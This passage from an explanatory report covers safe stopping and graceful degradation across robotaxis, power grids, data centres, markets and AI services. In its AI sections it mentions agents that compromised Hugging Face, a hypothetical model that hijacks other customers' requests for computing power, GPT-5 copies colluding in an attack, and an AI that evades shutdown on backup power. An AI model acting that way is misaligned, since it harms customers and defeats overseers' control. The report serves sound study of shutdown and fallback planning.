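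Some regulators now prefer a more modest term. A May 2026 proposal, listed by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table of a draft UN rule. In June, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One part of them, Regulation 185, is not yet in force, and countries have six months from 30 July to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

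An older rule already sets out a stop second by second. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* covers systems that drive a car along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat does something else. When such a system can't continue, it has to follow this sequence:

1. It warns the driver to take over.
2. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the warning began. It may start immediately if the car or the system has a severe fault.
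3. It switches on the hazard lights and slows the car, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.
4. It brings the car to a standstill, unless the driver takes over first.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, the car would travel about 360 metres during the warning. Braking at the limit would take another 9 seconds and about 160 metres, so the car would stop about 19 seconds and half a kilometre after the warning began. When a handover is foreseeable, for instance at the end of the motorway, the system must warn the driver early enough for the car to stop before that point.

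The original version of the regulation let the car stop in its own lane, where the vehicle behind might hit it. This was less dangerous when the maximum speed was 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the amendment that raised the limit also added provisions for changing lanes, which let a suitably equipped car move towards the hard shoulder.

The rules cover much less of what happens after the car has stopped. Kröger and Brettin point out that under EU rules a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. They found no instructions for removing a car whose fault persists, and few for one that can still drive with reduced performance. The operator may suddenly have to decide what to do, after hours of monotony and with incomplete data, which is the kind of problem Bainbridge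 described.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Koopman reconstructs the next few seconds from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent:

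| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
| 5.8 | The software registers that a wheel is slipping and begins a gradual stop |
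| 8.8 | The car stops for the last time |

The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

The software had classified the crash as a side impact, after which clearing the lane might have been sensible. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises Exponent's explanation that the system had failed to locate the pedestrian and was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. Without these errors, it would have made an emergency stop.

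The car was already stopped, the safest state available to it, but a twentieth of a second later it began moving again to try to reach a safer one. Staying still would have left the pedestrian trapped but prevented the dragging. Emergency crews later asked the remote staff to keep the car where it was until they could free her.

Cruise had a reason to get stopped cars out of the road quickly. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes how, two months before the crash, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. Koopman suggests that criticism of such incidents may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved without waiting for advice. This is a guess about the company's motives, but it's plausible that an attempt to make stopping less harmful made this crash worse.

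Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and that nobody let it move until they know where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be under it. This rule would need exceptions, because a car stopped on a level crossing with a train approaching should probably move.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. By 2 November Cruise had recalled 950 cars to correct software that could make them pull over after a crash when they should have stayed still. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Koopman argues that Cruise's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging did more to end its operations than the crash did, so the company's collapse is weak evidence about whether its engineering was fixable.

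### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its robotaxis to treat dark signals as four-way stops. A car sometimes also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new.

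According to a filing that Waymo (2026) made to a California regulator, 829 of its cars spent some time in the area without power between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, replies slowed, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they usually did not end up stranded.

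City officials gave a harsher account at a public hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars in at least 63 cases, which matches the company's percentage. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 were in the area, so that figure probably counts stops rather than cars.

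Each of these waits made sense for the individual car. A car that is uncertain about a dark junction should pause, and a pause of a few seconds does little harm. But the third test depends on how long the pause lasts, and every car had the same group of remote workers as its fallback, which was too small for a city-wide blackout. Suppose the workers can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive. The queue then grows by ten cars a minute until Waymo adds staff or the requests slow down.

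Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark an area as having no power, so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check. At the hearing, Waymo said it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and created a way to deal with the most urgent problems first. It refused to disclose how many cars each remote worker supports or how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without those numbers, outsiders can't judge whether the changes would be enough in a longer blackout.

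### Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan

The Chinese technology company Baidu runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go, whose largest fully driverless operation in China is in Wuhan. At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, Wuhan police began receiving reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police said nobody was injured, but Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes online videos in which other vehicles had run into some of the stopped cars.

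How badly passengers were affected depended on where their cars stopped. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen showed that help would arrive within about five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button, spoke to an operator, opened the door and walked away. A passenger can't safely do the same on an elevated ring road with fast traffic on both sides. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, describes people trapped on such a road for almost two hours until traffic police rescued them.

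The commentary attributes the failure to the cars losing their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which made them stop on the spot, as programmed. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Police mentioned only a suspected system failure, and FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not published the cause or what it had changed.

If the explanation is right, Wuhan is the closest of the three cases to a provider withdrawing an AI model, because the cars lost a remote service while their own cameras and brakes presumably still worked. A human driver whose phone loses its signal keeps driving, or at least finds somewhere to park, but the Apollo Go cars stopped where they were. Stopping on a ring road fails the first test, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is not in a low-harm state.

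Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. By late April, China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that authorisations resumed in July. Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in early August, after one evening's failure had left passengers without the service for four months. It returned only to outlying districts with simpler roads, and some users there waited a long time without getting a car.

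In February 2026, Chinese regulators were already working on where a car should stop. A draft rule for cars with a human driver on standby described moving the car somewhere it would not hinder traffic if the driver failed to take over (Caixin Global, *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars*, 2026). After Wuhan, the June draft of a national standard also required a car to handle unstable communications or failed remote help sensibly with its own equipment, according to the commentary. China issued the final standard on 30 July. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers both driverless cars and those with a driver on standby (People's Daily Online, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026).

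Shanghai has gone further on staffing. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, summarises city rules, which took effect on 30 October, for driverless cars in tests and demonstrations. A company must send somebody to an immobilised car within 15 minutes. It also needs one remote safety officer per car, although officials can let one officer supervise up to three cars. Such a limit makes a surge in requests less likely to overwhelm the staff, but the company loses much of the saving from removing drivers.

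### Why neither choice works as a default

The three companies' cars needed different corrections. Cruise's recall was meant to keep its cars still in some situations where they would previously have moved. Waymo changed its system so that its cars would hesitate less. The Chinese draft would make cars that lose their connection rely on their own equipment instead of remote staff. Each change makes sense for the failure that prompted it, but could have done harm in one of the other cases. A rule that a car must always stay where it first stops would have prevented the pedestrian in San Francisco from being dragged, but would have left cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads.

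These incidents became known because they went badly, so they can't show how often stopping is a mistake. Tandon and colleagues also draw on publicly documented incidents, which leave out the crashes that a cautious stop prevented and the many times when a car stopped, waited and drove on without complaint. The evidence therefore does not support programming cars to keep going whenever they are uncertain, but it does show that a stop needs as much design and testing as any other manoeuvre.

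A driverless car has cameras and a map, so its software can at least try to distinguish a hard shoulder from a fast lane before it stops. The provider of a language model, by contrast, often can't identify the hospitals and control rooms that depend on the model, so it can't assume that shutting the model down is safe for them. Nor can it assume that leaving a dangerous model running is safe for everyone else.

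## What happens when many systems stop at the same moment?

A stop that is safe for one machine can be dangerous when thousands stop at once. The robotaxis that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff were a small example, and electricity grids provide a better documented one. Germany had a sensible stopping rule for small solar installations, but had to change the settings on hundreds of thousands of them because there were too many to stop safely at the same time. Data centres that run AI now cause a similar problem on the demand side when they suddenly stop drawing power.

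### Frequency and reserve

Mains electricity is alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. It completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is practically the same in Portugal as in Poland.

A power grid's frequency stays steady only while power stations produce as much electricity as customers use. If a large factory switches off, the surplus energy makes the generators spin faster and the frequency rises. If a power station fails, the frequency falls. According to SMARD, the German regulator's electricity data site, a change of more than 0.2 Hz triggers protective equipment that disconnects networks and plants.

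Grid operators correct imbalances with a *reserve*, mostly generators that can change their output within seconds. Continental Europe holds about 3 gigawatts (GW) of it. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the output of a large power station. The reserve would cover the simultaneous loss of two nuclear units connected at the same point, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014), a study by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

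### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Degner, Arnold and colleagues write in *Utility-scale PV systems* that small generators in Europe used to have to "disconnect at the first sign of trouble". This made sense because if a storm cuts a village off from the main grid, solar panels on its roofs can keep the local wires live, and an engineer who thinks the wires are dead may touch one. An abnormal frequency is a sign that an area may have been cut off.

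Rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 required generators on Germany's low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, according to Döring of the consultancy Ecofys. Solar power was negligible at the time, so losing all of it would hardly have mattered. By mid-2012 Germany had about 31 GW of solar capacity, some 70% of it on the low-voltage network.

*Grid-related ancillary services*, an explainer from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that about 9 GW would have switched off at 50.2 Hz, and Döring gives a worst case of about 14 GW. Both figures are at least three times the reserve.

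The frequency reaches 50.2 Hz when there is slightly too much power, and the sudden loss of 9 GW would turn that small surplus into a large shortage. ENTSO-E simulated a sunny day with low demand. The frequency starts at 50.1 Hz, which can happen in normal operation. Then 2 GW of demand disappears, as it might if the cable that exports power from France to Britain failed. The frequency passes 50.2 Hz, and about 6.3 GW of small generators, mostly solar, switch off together.

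The grid's frequency then falls. Other small generators are set to disconnect at 49.8, 49.7, 49.6 and 49.5 Hz, and each loss lowers the frequency further. At 49 Hz, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. The sequence takes less than a minute.

That forecast was for the period after Germany and Italy had corrected their own equipment. Until then, ENTSO-E expected the frequency to fall so steeply on such a day that the first round of customer disconnections would not prevent a collapse.

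No such collapse happened. Döring notes that the frequency in Germany did reach 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and the European grid failure of 2006, but the country had far less solar power then. The evidence for the danger therefore comes from simulations, in which ENTSO-E made pessimistic assumptions where it was uncertain. ENTSO-E also declined to weigh the cost of prevention against the probability of a blackout, arguing that a building needs fire stairs however unlikely a fire is. This argument is easier to accept when prevention is cheap, as it turned out to be in Germany.

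The same fault existed when grid frequency fell too low. BMWi reports that wind, biomass and other plants with a combined capacity of 27 GW would have switched off at 49.5 Hz, when the grid would already have been short of power.

### The rule that replaced it

New German solar installations have had to follow a different rule since January 2012. Each has an *inverter*, a device that converts the panels' output into alternating current. When the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz, the inverter reduces its output gradually, by 40% of the current level for each further hertz:

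output = P × [1 − 0.4 × (f − 50.2)]

Here P is the plant's output at the moment the frequency passed 50.2 Hz, and f is the current frequency. At 50.7 Hz, the frequency is 0.5 Hz over the limit, so the plant cuts its output by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. A plant that was producing 100 kilowatts (kW) drops to 80 kW instead of shutting off. Under the new rule, the plant still disconnects completely, but only in a severe disturbance, when the frequency rises above 51.5 Hz.

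For solar plants producing 9 GW between them, the two rules compare as follows:

| Grid frequency | Output lost under the old rule | Output lost under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50.3 Hz | 9 GW | 0.36 GW |
| 50.7 Hz | 9 GW | 1.8 GW |
| 51.2 Hz | 9 GW | 3.6 GW |
| Above 51.5 Hz | 9 GW | 9 GW |

The new rule is also self-correcting, because the surplus shrinks as the plants reduce their output, and they stop reducing it once the frequency stops rising. Under the old rule, the plants could not cut their output by just enough to remove the surplus.

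Many older inverters could not follow the new curve. The Bundesministerium für Wirtschaft und Technologie's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012), an ordinance, ranked the solutions. Inverters that could reduce their output gradually had to do so. Those that could only switch on or off could continue doing that, but each at its own frequency between 50.25 and 51 Hz. Grid companies had to spread these settings evenly across the affected capacity, so that a large group of on-off inverters would behave almost like one inverter reducing its output gradually. Owners could leave an old inverter unchanged if even this would have required replacing it.

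FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary by a German grid technology forum, estimated that the retrofit would involve about 315,000 installations and cost €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 each. Döring later put the number of installations at about 400,000. Most of the work was a software update or a change of settings, but someone usually had to visit the site, which limited progress to 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month. Electricity customers paid for the retrofit through network charges and a renewable energy levy. Systems of 10 kW or less, such as those on most family homes, were exempt.

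The ordinance set deadlines from August 2013 to the end of 2014, with the largest plants first. Germany had retrofitted about 200,000 installations by August 2014, according to pv magazine (2014), which reported that work on the medium-sized ones had run late because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers were involved. The setting took years to correct, though choosing a different one in 2005 would have cost almost nothing. Clean Energy Wire, a news service, says that gradual reduction has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018 and has already helped steady the frequency in real disturbances.

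### The American change to ride-through

The main American standard for connecting small generators, IEEE 1547, went through a similar change. EPRI's *Current Status of Equipment and Practices* explains that the first edition appeared in 2003, when there were few such generators. That edition required them to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency left a set range, for example within 0.16 seconds if the frequency rose above 60.5 Hz.

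The 2018 edition of the standard requires *ride-through*, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance, according to EPRI Journal's *How a Revised National Standard for Distributed Energy Resources Could Change*. NREL, a US government energy laboratory, simulated about 9 GW of small generators in the western United States under both editions and found that the revision helps keep the grid stable.

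One reason for the revision was an incident in 2016, when a short circuit between power lines during a California wildfire distorted the voltage. Solar inverters miscalculated the grid's frequency, and 1.2 GW of solar power switched off (Darbali-Zamora, Johnson and colleagues, *Evaluation of Photovoltaic Inverters Under Balanced and Unbalanced Voltage Phase Angle Jump*). The error would have been trivial in a single inverter, but many inverters made it at the same time.

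### Data centres that leave the grid

Data centres disturb the grid when they stop using power, as solar plants do when they stop supplying it. On 10 July 2024, at about 7 pm, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in Virginia. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds, according to the *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the grid's protective equipment cleared all of them correctly.

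Nearby data centres nevertheless cut their demand by about 1,500 MW because their own equipment had switched them to batteries and backup generators. Many used a control that counts voltage dips and moves the site to backup power after detecting a set number, typically three within a minute. The site then stays off the grid until somebody reconnects it by hand. Most of the lost demand did not return for hours.

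The control makes sense for a single data centre, because repeated dips may mean that a longer power cut is coming. It caused trouble because so many neighbouring sites had similar settings and detected the same dips. No serious harm followed. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and operators had to switch off voltage-support equipment because the voltage had risen too high. POWER Magazine points out that none of this appears as a problem in a data centre's own records.

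A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM Inside Lines, the news site of the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, reports in *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* that a mechanical failure put another Virginia line out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused others using 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM puts the total drop in demand at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves. Its operators reduced output from power stations and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

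That second wave is more worrying because those data centres were reacting partly to the first group's disconnection. The grid withstood this too, but PJM already serves about 10 GW of such large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

### What regulators have required since

Regulators were already working on rules by the time of the 2026 event. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert issued on 4 May, gave grid companies seven "essential actions", including finding out how fast each data centre can raise or lower its demand and setting up a way to send it instructions. Companies had to report their progress, but NERC can't penalise them for failing to act. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that demand had dropped within seconds, leaving operators little or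 no room to respond.

Binding rules are coming. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the federal energy regulator issued six days before the July event, gave NERC until 31 December to file standards. The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers computing sites of 50 MW or more with a high-voltage connection, according to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026). But PJM does not expect NERC's ride-through requirements until 2027.

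NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM wants its ride-through rule to start on 16 January 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Existing data centres would have at least a year to comply.

Texas moved first. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) contains the rule that the operator of most of the state's grid introduced on 1 August 2026:

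- Large computing sites must stay connected for as long as the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds in a wider range.
- After a short voltage dip, they must return to at least 90% of their previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering.
- They may not leave just because they have counted several dips. If their equipment can't manage without such a control, it must tolerate at least six dips in 90 seconds, which would cover the six faults in Virginia.

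The Texas rule exempts sites that were running by 14 November 2025, unless they make major changes. ERCOT had been recording such incidents since 2022, so the rule leaves out many of the sites most likely to have caused them. ERCOT may instead ask exempt sites to reduce their power use at times, according to its *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). Germany went further and changed its old equipment.

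Some companies and trade groups questioned whether suitable technology was available and whether ERCOT had authority over electricity customers. Technology companies told regulators that compliance could cost billions of dollars, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. If a site fails to ride through a disturbance and its continued operation poses an imminent risk, ERCOT can order it to disconnect.

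### Ordering a data centre to halt

The Texas rule and PJM's proposal cover data centres that leave the grid during a disturbance. Neither sets how fast a data centre should power down if a government orders it to, as a proposed British law would allow. PJM plans to develop limits on the speed of such changes later.

Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 MW. If it trips, that demand disappears within about a second. Power stations can't reduce their output that quickly, so frequency and voltage rise until output has fallen to match demand. If the data centre instead ramps down over 20 minutes, demand falls by 50 MW a minute and operators can turn down power stations at the same rate. They can also adjust the local voltage in advance.

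A large grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of one such site. Continental Europe's grid is designed to withstand losing 2 GW of demand, and the eastern United States has lost almost twice that without serious damage. The risk is greater if the order covers many sites. An order to halt every large computing site in PJM's area could remove more than 2.5 times as much demand as the July event did.

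If twenty minutes is too long to leave a dangerous AI running, staff could stop it at once and have the chips perform meaningless calculations while the site's power use falls gradually. This works only if staff still control the computers. If they don't, officials may want to cut the electricity, but that could fail because data centres can run on backup power, as those in Virginia did after they left the grid. Cutting the supply would disturb the grid just as much, and the AI could keep running until the backup power ran out or somebody disabled it.

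Losing demand can also help a grid that is short of power. According to BMWi, Germany paid large companies to be ready to switch off 3,000 MW on request, half of it within seconds and the rest within 15 minutes. Texas RE's *Large Load Update* describes a state law that provides for cutting data centres' power use in grid emergencies. Under these arrangements, the grid operator chooses when to cut demand, but an official who orders a halt because of something an AI has done may not know whether the grid has too much power or too little. Calling the grid operator first would take a minute or two and could prevent a serious mistake.

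The two kinds of emergency could also coincide. If an AI were attacking the electricity system, the frequency might already be unstable when the shutdown order arrived. A Texas data centre could then be told both to stay connected and to shut down.

Restarting needs similar care. NERC warns that demand returning too quickly can be as hard to manage as a sudden change in generation. ENTSO-E recommends that small generators wait until the frequency has been stable for one to five minutes, then raise output by no more than 20% of their maximum per minute. If a shutdown order ended for every data centre at once, a similar limit on how quickly they resumed drawing power would prevent a second disturbance.

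### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, investigated this "flash crash" and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September.

At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, an investment company began selling about $4.1 billion of contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. Its program set the pace of selling by the volume of trading, regardless of price, and prices fell rapidly. Many trading firms had automated systems that paused when prices moved abnormally, so that staff could check for bad data or dangerous losses. Pausing is prudent for any one firm, but these firms also supplied much of the market's *liquidity*, meaning enough willing buyers and sellers for people to trade without moving the price much. When many of them paused or cut back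 together, hardly any buyers remained.

Sell orders then traded against whatever bids were left, including one-cent placeholders that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments before. The exchanges and regulators later agreed to cancel those trades.

A different pause helped end the fall. At 2:45 pm the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically halted trading in the index contracts for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. The exchange's halt stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' pauses had removed buyers while sellers kept selling. Shutting down an AI service is more like the firms' pauses, because a hospital can't stop patients from arriving while its software is off.

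### How far the comparison applies to AI services

The German rule became dangerous because the number of solar plants grew, even though nobody changed the rule. A rule that an AI agent must halt whenever its monitoring software raises an alarm could become dangerous in the same way. A false alarm would be a nuisance with a few hundred agents in use, but if millions used the same monitor, a faulty update to it could stop them all at once, much as one miscalculation switched off 1.2 GW of solar power in California. If the agents' backups also relied on that monitor, this would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables both a system and its backup.

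AI services could also have a second wave like the one in Virginia. Suppose three providers each have the same capacity and use 75% of it. If a government shuts one down and its customers divide equally between the other two, each of those would need 112.5% of its capacity. Requests would start to fail for customers who had never used the first provider, and programs that automatically repeat failed requests would add to the load. If all three had been using only 60% of their capacity, the remaining two could have handled everyone at 90%.

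But AI services are less tightly connected than a grid. Every generator in continental Europe responds to the same frequency within seconds, even if its owner has no dealings with the plant that failed. A hospital that uses one provider's model can lose service when another provider's model shuts down only if the two services share something, such as a data centre, a software vendor or a fallback. Many AI requests can also wait in a queue, whereas a grid has to balance supply and demand continuously. A failure should therefore usually spread more slowly between AI services, giving people some time to intervene.

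Grid operators also know much more about their system. ENTSO-E could show that 9 GW was too much to lose at once because it knew the reserve was 3 GW and had a tested model of how the frequency would respond. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for AI, such as how much demand the remaining providers could take over in an hour. That makes it harder to tell when a shutdown rule that is safe for one system has become unsafe because thousands of systems follow it.

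The German remedy may not suit a dangerous AI either. Reducing a solar plant's output by 20% removes 20% of its contribution to the surplus. Some harms from AI are similar, since a model that criminals use to send fraudulent messages does less damage if it sends fewer. But if a model will explain how to make a weapon, one answer to the wrong person may be enough to cause the harm, so cutting the model's traffic by 20% barely reduces the danger.

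## What would graceful degradation look like for an AI service?

Cutting a model's traffic is the mildest step a provider can take. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists several others between slowing a service and shutting it down. Much of the list comes from an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues, and the procedure for using it comes from cybersecurity, where companies already plan how to contain incidents and recover from them.

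### From a slower service to none

In rough order of how much service customers lose, a provider can take six steps:

1. Slow the service. The provider limits how many requests each customer can send per hour. A hospital program that sends 40 an hour would not notice a limit of 100, but a law firm that has the model read 10,000 documents would fall behind.
2. Block particular users. The provider closes accounts that it has caught misusing the model. This does little if the same people can open new ones.
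3. Disable a capability. The model might keep answering questions but lose the ability to browse the web, run code or operate other software. Chatbot users may barely notice, whereas an agent that works through other software stops.
4. Move traffic to an earlier or weaker model. Customers' programs keep getting answers, though the answers may be worse or arrive in a format that the programs can't read.
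5. Keep only essential users. The provider shuts out everyone except the customers on a list that it made in advance.
6. Stop. The provider withdraws the model from everyone. If that is not enough, it can cut power to the machines or destroy the model.

A provider can skip steps or combine them. For example, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if somebody used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the provider should keep safety-critical customers on the current model and move everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem. H.R. 9917 lists similar steps for the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider.

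Having so many steps is useful because it lets a provider act on weaker evidence. A company that can only stop everything will want to be nearly certain first, but one with milder options can slow a suspicious account on a hunch and apologise later if it was wrong. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend a low threshold for mild measures and a high one for a shutdown.

Some dangers develop too quickly for people to debate which step to take. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents compromised Hugging Face. According to Axios, staff who receive an alert about an agent must now pause its activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, and the company wants shutdowns for severe problems to become fully automatic. Pausing when in doubt is safer if the agent is rogue, but it interrupts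 harmless work when staff are slow to identify a false alarm.

In one hypothetical incident in *Deployment Corrections*, a provider goes from normal service to a full shutdown in one night. A user asks a new model to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the model hijacks other customers' requests and replaces them with its own. From 1 am, about 15% of replies are unrelated to what customers asked, rising to about 30% by 3 am. An automatic rule disconnects everyone except a small group of essential users. By 5 am the night team has worked out that something is hijacking requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows the company's plan and shuts the model down.

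Until then, the essential users kept getting an unrelated answer to about one request in seven. For an emergency department, an unrelated answer may be worse than no answer, because staff who see an error message know they have to sort patients by hand. Keeping essential users connected protects them only if the model still works properly, so this approach is better suited to misuse by outsiders than to a fault in the model.

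O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their approach. None of the measures work on copies of a model that the provider no longer controls, whether they were published or stolen. A cautious company may lose customers to rivals that keep similar models running. Contracts can require customers to maintain a fallback, but customers may prepare badly or not at all. For some decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, it may be wiser to keep AI out than to plan for its removal.

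Having mild options can also be dangerous, because a company under commercial pressure may try each one in turn while a threat that requires an immediate shutdown continues.

### The safe fallback proposal

A later proposal, called *safe fallback*, would turn one part of this approach into a regulation. Companies that supply AI for important uses would have to plan and test a quick switch to something safer, much as hospitals must have backup power.

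Its main example was written when GPT-5 was still hypothetical. A company uses GPT-5 to watch its network for attacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are colluding to launch one. OpenAI notifies customers who use the model for network defence and immediately redirects their requests to GPT-4, rewriting the prompts to suit the older model. The company's own on-call security experts provide extra monitoring. OpenAI can keep GPT-5 running for customers who use it for other purposes, or move them to GPT-4 too.

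This improves on a list of essential users because it moves those users off the suspect model. But GPT-4 would then have to spot attacks by a stronger model when detecting them mattered most. The proposal also leaves open which fallback would be right for most other uses.

A safe fallback would also cost money every day, because the provider would have to keep machines ready for the old model and customers would have to check every change to their programs on both models. A provider whose model has thousands of uses could hardly test a fallback for each, so a workable rule would probably cover only uses where an interruption could injure people.

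### What AI companies have promised

According to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025. These frameworks explain how the companies test for severe dangers and what they will do about them, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Some of these conditions, including Amazon's and Meta's, are promises not to release a dangerous model, so they do not help a customer who already depends on one.

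Anthropic had made the clearest promise about models already in use. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could supply at once, Anthropic would try interim measures, such as blocking some replies or using a weaker model on some subjects. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July no longer contains that commitment. The company rewrote the policy in February, arguing that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections may set the pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, and says it would "strongly consider pausing" in others.

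The other large companies have published less. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an internal plan for investigating and containing safety incidents, but does not describe how OpenAI would withdraw a model or what customers would get instead. OpenAI was preparing a new version of its separate Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets Google update its safeguards after an incident but does not include a procedure for withdrawing a model. NVIDIA's framework mentions returning to an earlier version, discontinuing a model and holding regular drills, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

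Companies may well have unpublished procedures. Anthropic had Opus 4.8 available when it withdrew Fable 5, and *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that several vendors already offer documented ways to throttle, suspend or terminate access. But a hospital can't plan around an unpublished procedure, because it needs to know which replacement model it would get and how soon.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for standard response plans for providers, the organisations that deploy their models, and regulators, and for exercises that simulate events such as model theft. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, recommends that responders preserve evidence as well as keep the service running. These aims can conflict, because hastily restoring an earlier version may overwrite records that investigators need.

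### When an agent stops halfway

If a chatbot stops in the middle of a reply, the user can ask another one the same question. But an agent may already have changed something in the outside world, and stopping it can leave the change half made.

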